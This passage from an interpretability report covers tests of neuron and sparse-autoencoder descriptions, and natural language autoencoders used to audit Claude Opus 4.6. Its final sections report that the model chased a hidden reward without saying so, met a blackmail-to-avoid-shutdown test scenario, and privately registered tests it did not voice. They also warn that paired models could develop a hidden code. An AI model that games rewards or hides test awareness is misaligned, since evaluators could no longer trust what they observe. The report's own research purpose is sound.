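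### Five ways to evaluate a description

In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf sort the tests of concept descriptions into five families. Each can support a different claim about a description:

| Family | How the test works | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive simulation | A language model predicts activations from the description | The description is informative enough to predict activations on the test texts | Errors on texts outside the sample |
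| Input-based | The tester compares activations on texts that fit the description and texts that don't | The description separates activating from non-activating texts | Whether the model uses the unit |
| Output-based | The tester changes the unit's activation and observes the output | The unit has the effect described | Effects on prompts that nobody tried |
| Semantic similarity | A program compares the description with a known correct label | The method can find concepts that are already known | Anything without a known label |
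| Human evaluation | People judge the description, usually against top examples | The description is readable and plausible | Whatever the examples leave out |

Predictive simulation is the most widely used automated test, partly because it needs no known correct description to compare against. But it relies on a second language model that nobody fully understands either, and a high score may come from a good description or from the simulator's ability to guess patterns. Some newer versions ask the simulator only whether a text would activate the unit, which is easier than predicting a number for every token.

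Input-based tests, which build on the framework of Huang and colleagues, can catch descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, but their results depend on which non-matching texts the tester chooses. If the tester compares legal clauses only with weather reports, a neuron that responds to all formal writing will look like a detector for legal clauses.

Feldhus and Kopf consider output-based tests the most rigorous, because they can show that a description captures more than a correlation. But a description can pass such a test and still be wrong about which inputs activate the unit, so output-based and input-based tests can't replace each other. Semantic similarity has the narrowest use, because it can check a method only when the right description is already known. Even then, vague labels can score well, like "depictions" in the comparison of image-neuron labels.

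People could judge all of these things, but human evaluation is less common here than in related fields. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this partly to the cost and difficulty of labeling polysemantic units. They also note that most automated tests measure only correlation, and call for a benchmark of units with agreed descriptions. Such a benchmark would make methods easier to compare but might favor units that people already find easy to describe.

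### Were the neurons legible all along?

The poor scores of 2023 could mean that neurons are the wrong unit to describe or that the descriptions were bad. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the GPT-4 project, now mainly blames the tools and models of the time. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in modern networks have one main function. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

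Much of the argument in Cammarata's essay concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote made it a standard example of polysemanticity. After looking at the same images again, he decided that the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

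He then addresses superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. In the 2020 paper, a car feature appeared to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. He says the smaller versions learned coarser concepts, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, and did not pack unrelated concepts together as the superposition hypothesis suggests they might have.

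He reports a preliminary audit of an open language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audit treats the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for larger models.

When a neuron seems to do several things, Cammarata often finds that one function grew out of another, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons only looked polysemantic because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text, until Cammarata noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat"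 came next. In another case from the essay, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron for "pr" also responded to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata compares the 90 percent with about 1.7 percent in the 2023 project, by that project's most generous measure. thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata rechecked GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Since the model is the same, the rise must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

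Cammarata says his percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. By that standard, the neuron in our example might count as a neuron for legal clauses, even though 950 of its 1,000 passages are about something else. Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, so they would have given the same neuron a recall of 5 percent.

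Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised a similar objection. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

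There is also a risk of finding a common theme after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, and suggests that all are manufactured in Italy. The V-shape description is more convincing because it makes predictions about new images, some of which could have failed. A pool table has little to do with cats or cars, and a round shape should not activate the neuron. For the language models, it would help to know how often the same auditors find one main job in a random mixture of neurons.

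Even a correct description of every neuron might not be enough to predict what a network will do. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that a neuron for pointed objects, when active together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Cammarata now pays more attention to a neuron's effects. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares neurons to gates and says it is better to ask what a neuron lets through. If so, a list of the inputs that activate a neuron is incomplete because it leaves out the neuron's effects.

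Some OpenAI employees called the essay a major moment in the history of science. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors, considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. The essay has not been peer-reviewed, and Cammarata has promised a companion paper with more detail on the language models.

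The dispute affects which unit researchers should try to describe. If Cammarata is right, they can work directly with a network's own neurons. Most have assumed they can't, and Feldhus and Kopf call sparse autoencoders the default solution to polysemanticity. Researchers label the features that autoencoders learn much as Bills and colleagues labeled neurons. EleutherAI estimates that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

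## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions using only the activations of the network being studied. The investigator chooses the size of the dictionary but supplies no labels, word list or questions. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it will match a single concept, which many neurons did not seem to do.

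Explaining a network's representations with a sparse autoencoder can go wrong in four separate ways. The network may not use the features, a different dictionary may fit just as well, part of each activation may remain unexplained, and someone still has to put the features into words.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every feature:

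z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction. The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, and the decoder determines what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a student project on an image classifier, used 8,192 features for activations of 768 numbers.

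Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of all the feature strengths, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

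### Why sparsity might produce readable features

The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers expect readable features because of the superposition hypothesis. If a network builds its activations by adding up a few feature directions, a dictionary of those directions should reconstruct the activations with low loss.

In the two-neuron layer from the start of the report, "in French" had the direction (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with one feature per neuron needs both features to rebuild the activation for a French text, with a total strength of 1.37. An SAE with a feature for the French direction needs only that feature, with a strength of 1, so the penalty is lower for the dictionary that matches the concept.

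But the same penalty can also favour a dictionary that combines properties the network represents separately. The activation for a French recipe is (1, 0), the sum of the two directions, and the penalty for using both features is 2. A single "French recipe" feature with the direction (1, 0) rebuilds the activation just as well, with a penalty of 1. If French recipes are common, learning this feature lowers the SAE's loss.

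Early results were encouraging. In 2023, two groups, one of them Bricken and colleagues, applied SAEs to small language models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Templeton and colleagues (2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Other researchers trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on Google's Gemma 2 models. These examples can't show how many of the other features are equally meaningful, so researchers have relied on average scores. However, partly random systems can also score well.

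### SAEs trained on random networks

If a high interpretability score means that an SAE has found something the network learned, the score should drop when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

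- the ordinary trained model
- two copies with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones (one copy kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input)
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, so the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

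A random network can score this well because it still responds consistently to the same word. In an untrained model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". The description "papers" is accurate for the second feature, but the feature isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature, using the entropy

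H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is token i's share of the feature's total activation on its top examples. H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random ones it stayed low. So the SAEs did find something different in trained networks, but the average interpretability score didn't reflect it.

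Heap and colleagues used one family of models and one collection of text, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They mention a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The difference may be that single words, unlike most single chess moves, are already readable concepts.

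### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change, so the SAE can learn only when to use them.
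- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move a little. Each one must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each feature. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

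The reconstruction score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The probing test trains a probe on the one feature (or the five features) that best separated examples with a known concept from examples without it. The editing test copies feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

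The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In another test, a language model described 200 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which of 100 texts activated each feature. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

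Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that doing well on these tests therefore doesn't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because their summary takes the best baseline for each test and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE matches the trained one on editing but not on probing, and the frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three model layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

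The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can align with a real one much more closely than a random direction typically would. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a direction at right angles, explained variance fell to 0.69. Probing and editing scores fell much less, to 0.64 and 0.68, which supports their argument that small adjustments are enough for good scores on these tests.

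The encoder could learn freely in both versions with a restricted decoder. Descriptions and probes depend on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, so good scores are not so surprising. The frozen encoder is a fairer control for readability, and with it only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for features whose activation patterns come mostly from random numbers. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

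The editing test has a further weakness at the other two layers, one in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others, an average of 0.5. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 at these layers and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. These scores may be similar only because none of the edits had much effect.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and comparing their scores on each test.

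### Recovering features from a known dictionary

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, which nobody could do for a real network.

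When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth type called Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

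TopK's success in the easier version shows that the features were recoverable in principle. Its advantage did not carry over to real activations, where partly random TopK SAEs remained competitive with fully trained ones. Results also depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. In a smaller test by Heap and colleagues, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was right. Earlier artificial tests had typically used about two features per dimension, compared with 32 in the test discussed here. Researchers don't know how many features per dimension real networks have, or whether their activations have this form at all.

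### Another seed, another dictionary

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found a network's one true set of features, the seed shouldn't affect which features they learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors did too.

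SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Even among nine SAEs for the same layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but some of the unshared ones had good descriptions too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short fragments of longer words, so training only that SAE would have produced no feature for the country names. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

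Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear across runs. They matched features by a looser rule that compares only decoder directions. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer.

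Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to make up for how rarely they activate. The unstable features' descriptions also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable features. GPT-5 could tell from a description alone whether a feature was stable, with 88 percent accuracy.

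Still, the unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can cover the same plane, and each run produced a different set. If this also happens in real networks, it may make more sense to describe the plane than any one direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that this causes every unstable feature.

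Measuring stability can also reveal a problem that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had high-scoring descriptions. But a stable feature isn't necessarily a true one, because if the loss favors a "French recipe" feature, it will do so with every seed.

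Some of the instability is avoidable. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK at similar sparsity. Building a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often in several runs avoided most of this drop. Training for longer did not eliminate the instability, since about 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

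### Splitting and absorption

The dictionary's size also affects which features it contains. A larger SAE may have several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. Paulo and Belrose note that other researchers have also used a second SAE to break an SAE's features down into more specific ones. So the investigator's choice of size partly determines how specific the features are, and there may be no single correct level of detail.

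Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose use an example from Chanin and colleagues in which an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general feature should also activate on "lion", but it may not.

The sparsity penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, so it can keep a general feature off when a more specific one is active. Suppose the network represents "starts with L" and "lion" along two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2. If the "lion" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of 1.41, so the "starts with L" feature stays off.

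Someone who looked at the general feature's top examples would describe it as "words that start with L". That description would fit nearly every word they tried but fail on "lion", and the top examples would give them no reason to test that word. If they used the feature to check whether the network represents the first letter of "lion", they would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their SAEs, although the available measure may not have suited the part of the network they studied.

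### What the reconstruction leaves out

The fully trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' table leaves about 15 percent of the variance unexplained, so descriptions of its features can't cover that part. It might be mostly noise, or it might contain many rare features like the ones the SAEs missed in the artificial data. Failing to represent a property that matters only in unusual situations adds little to the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to represent it, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare failures.

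Explained variance also counts all variation equally, even if a small part of an activation decides the network's answer and a large part has no effect on it. Madsen and colleagues raise the related objection that a feature can help reconstruct an activation without being a unit that the network uses in its computation.

A nearly perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee clean features either. Sharma's SAE explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the aircraft classifier's activations, but several of the features Sharma examined were mixed. One responded mainly to the Boeing 737's rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engine.

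### Who names the features

An SAE produces a numbered list of directions. Sharma named features by looking at the 50 image patches that activated each one most. For language models, researchers usually have another model write the descriptions, which has the same problems as it did for GPT-2's neurons.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) separates finding features from naming them. Its SAE first learns features, without labels, from the image representations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A program then gives each feature a name from a large vocabulary. Because naming comes second, the vocabulary doesn't limit which features the SAE can find. But a missing word can still lead to a wrong name, as with INVERT's "African chameleon" neuron.

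### Known concepts and unknown ones

Two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, found that simple probes did better than SAEs on known concepts. Smith and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave SAE research a lower priority as a result. In the same year, Wu and colleagues reported that even simple baselines steered a model's output better than SAEs did.

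This makes sense because a probe uses labels to find the best direction for one concept. The SAE learned its directions before anyone specified the concept, and the information the probe uses may be split across several features or missing from the reconstruction.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. Probing and steering start with a concept the investigator already knows. Peng and colleagues argue that the positive results for SAEs come from tasks where the aim is to discover unknown concepts. For example, a health researcher might want to know what in a set of medical notes predicts a patient's outcome, or an auditor might want to find out what biases a model's decisions.

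Their main example is generating hypotheses, the subject of a separate paper by several of the same researchers. Suppose a newspaper wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. An SAE trained on a language model's representations of the headlines provides thousands of features. The researcher selects those that best predict clicks and has a language model describe them. If one description is "expresses surprise", the newspaper can label new headlines for surprise and check whether the ones that express it get more clicks.

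For this purpose, most of the problems in the control experiments matter little. The hypothesis is about headlines and readers, so it can be true even if the network has no single feature for surprise. A different seed might lead to different hypotheses, but that wouldn't make the first ones false. The researcher still needs to test hypotheses on new data, because some of the thousands of features will predict clicks by chance.

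An audit is more demanding, because its conclusion is about the model. Suppose an SAE feature described as "applicant's accent" predicts which job applicants a model rejects. The auditor can test the description on new applications, and a failed test would rule it out. Even if the description passes, the model might be relying on something correlated with accent, such as the applicant's home town. To find out, the auditor has to change the accent without changing the town, either in the application or in the activation, and see whether the decision changes.

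## Claude Opus 4.6: a model trained to put activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in words, whereas an SAE's features have to be named separately. It consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a short English text and one that turns the text back into an activation. The investigator supplies no labels, word list or question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which Anthropic had already used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it.

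### Tokens, prompts and questions

Earlier methods needed at least one of these. The logit lens, from 2020, is limited to the model's own vocabulary. A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final activation by a table with one row per token. The logit lens applies the same table to an activation from a middle layer, so its output is a ranking of single tokens.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model should first work out "black hole". In Llama-3.1-8B, a refined version of the lens ranks "black" eighth, and the reader can't tell whether that token comes from "black hole" or "black coffee". Their method has the model expand such tokens into candidate phrases, then scores each phrase against the original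 activation. On average across five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for 37 or 55 percent of prompts, depending on which lens provided the tokens.

Patchscopes, from 2024, produces longer answers. The investigator inserts the activation into a second prompt and has a language model describe it. This takes little preparation, but Gong and colleagues point to evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the activation. The model then produces a plausible phrase that describes something other than what the activation contains.

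*LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Training requires pairs of questions and correct answers, so the researchers use conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. For example, if the instruction is to talk about quantum mechanics, they know the correct answer to a question about the conversation's topic. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that training them first to reconstruct text from activations improves their performance.

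The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simply rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10 percent. In one test, an oracle asked about a request for help bypassing electronic locks invented an explanation about a memorable brand name.

### From activation to text and back

Training an NLA starts with three copies of the model under study. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

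The third copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, becomes the reconstructor. In the main Claude experiments, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The reconstructor receives only the passages. A final step multiplies its activation on the last token by a matrix and adds a fixed vector to estimate the original activation.

Plain copies don't work because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history broke off in the middle of the name "Joseon", and Claude's summary included the need to complete that name. They then trained the verbalizer to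 write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

The main phase of training needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes a text for an activation h, and the reconstructor computes a guess ĥ from that text. Both models are trained to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves ĥ a little closer to h at each step. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, which can't be adjusted gradually in the same way. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the smallest errors more likely.

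The researchers measure success as others do for SAEs, by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. They first scale every activation to length 1. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.40 from their mean, errors of this size give an FVE of 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. The warm start typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. So even the best of them lose about a fifth of the variation.

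This objective does not favour readable English, so the two models could develop a code that only they can decode. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty keep the text close to English. The penalty compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with those it had after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). If p is the current probability of a token and q is its probability after the warm start, the penalty is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the probabilities are unchanged and grows as the verbalizer's writing drifts.

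To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstruction didn't depend on the exact wording. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but shortening also removes information.

The prompt for the warm-start summaries lists kinds of feature to consider, such as genre, syntax and the direction of an argument, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. The finished verbalizers still write in the style of those summaries. An NLA therefore starts from another model's description of what a language model attends to, though training can change what the NLA's own descriptions contain.

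### English prompts, Russian replies

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", which suggests that the word didn't trigger the switch. The descriptions repeatedly presented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian.

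Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the names of languages in the descriptions for five conversations that ended with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the name of the reply's language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in that language. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so a general tendency of the verbalizer to mention foreign languages doesn't explain the result.

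Because the references appeared so early and on so little evidence, the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the reply in Russian, a model trained on the pair would learn to look for faint signs of a user's native language. The researchers searched for such pairs and found them.

The verbalizer had no access to this data, and the search could have found nothing, so finding the faulty examples is good evidence that the descriptions were broadly right. A stronger test of the cause would be to remove those examples, retrain the model and check whether the switching stops. The verbalizer also has the advantage of not needing a question. Someone who already suspected that the model took the user for a Russian could have asked an activation oracle, but the oracle might have said yes only because the question suggested it.

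In a second case from the same audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later went back to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

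They checked this account of where the answer came from with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each learned feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. This supports the account of the answer's source but does not test the interpretation of the model's motives.

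### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, already contained "rabbit". Earlier research had found the same kind of planning in Claude Haiku 3.5.

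If the model was planning to end on "rabbit", changing the plan should change the rhyme. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one to get a direction Δ. They then changed the activation at the line break to

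h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With α = 0.5, for example, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding a direction, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where the earlier research had located the planning.

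The new description in the rhyme edit contains the word "mouse", so the added direction may make "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this weakness. The system prompt contained a formula that gives a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

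This time the researchers changed references to a reward into references to a penalty, and applied the resulting direction at the token that ends the formula. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random direction of the same kind, and it always replied with a number. An increase in the word "penalty" can't directly explain a switch from even to odd. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that the experiment apparently can't be replicated through Anthropic's public interface.

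### Does the model recognise a test?

Developers test how a model behaves in invented situations, but the results may mislead if the model recognises them as tests. One such scenario tests whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but one of the NLA's descriptions contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

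To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grading model checked every description for references to a test, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions was flagged. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

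Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, with independent errors, would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers took their noise level from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

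According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, the rate was 16 percent in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified (a widely used set of programming problems), and below 1 percent for real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can look up what a model believes about its situation, so there was no correct answer to compare these figures with. The researchers instead made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, and checked whether the measure followed:

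- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure was generally higher on the evaluations.
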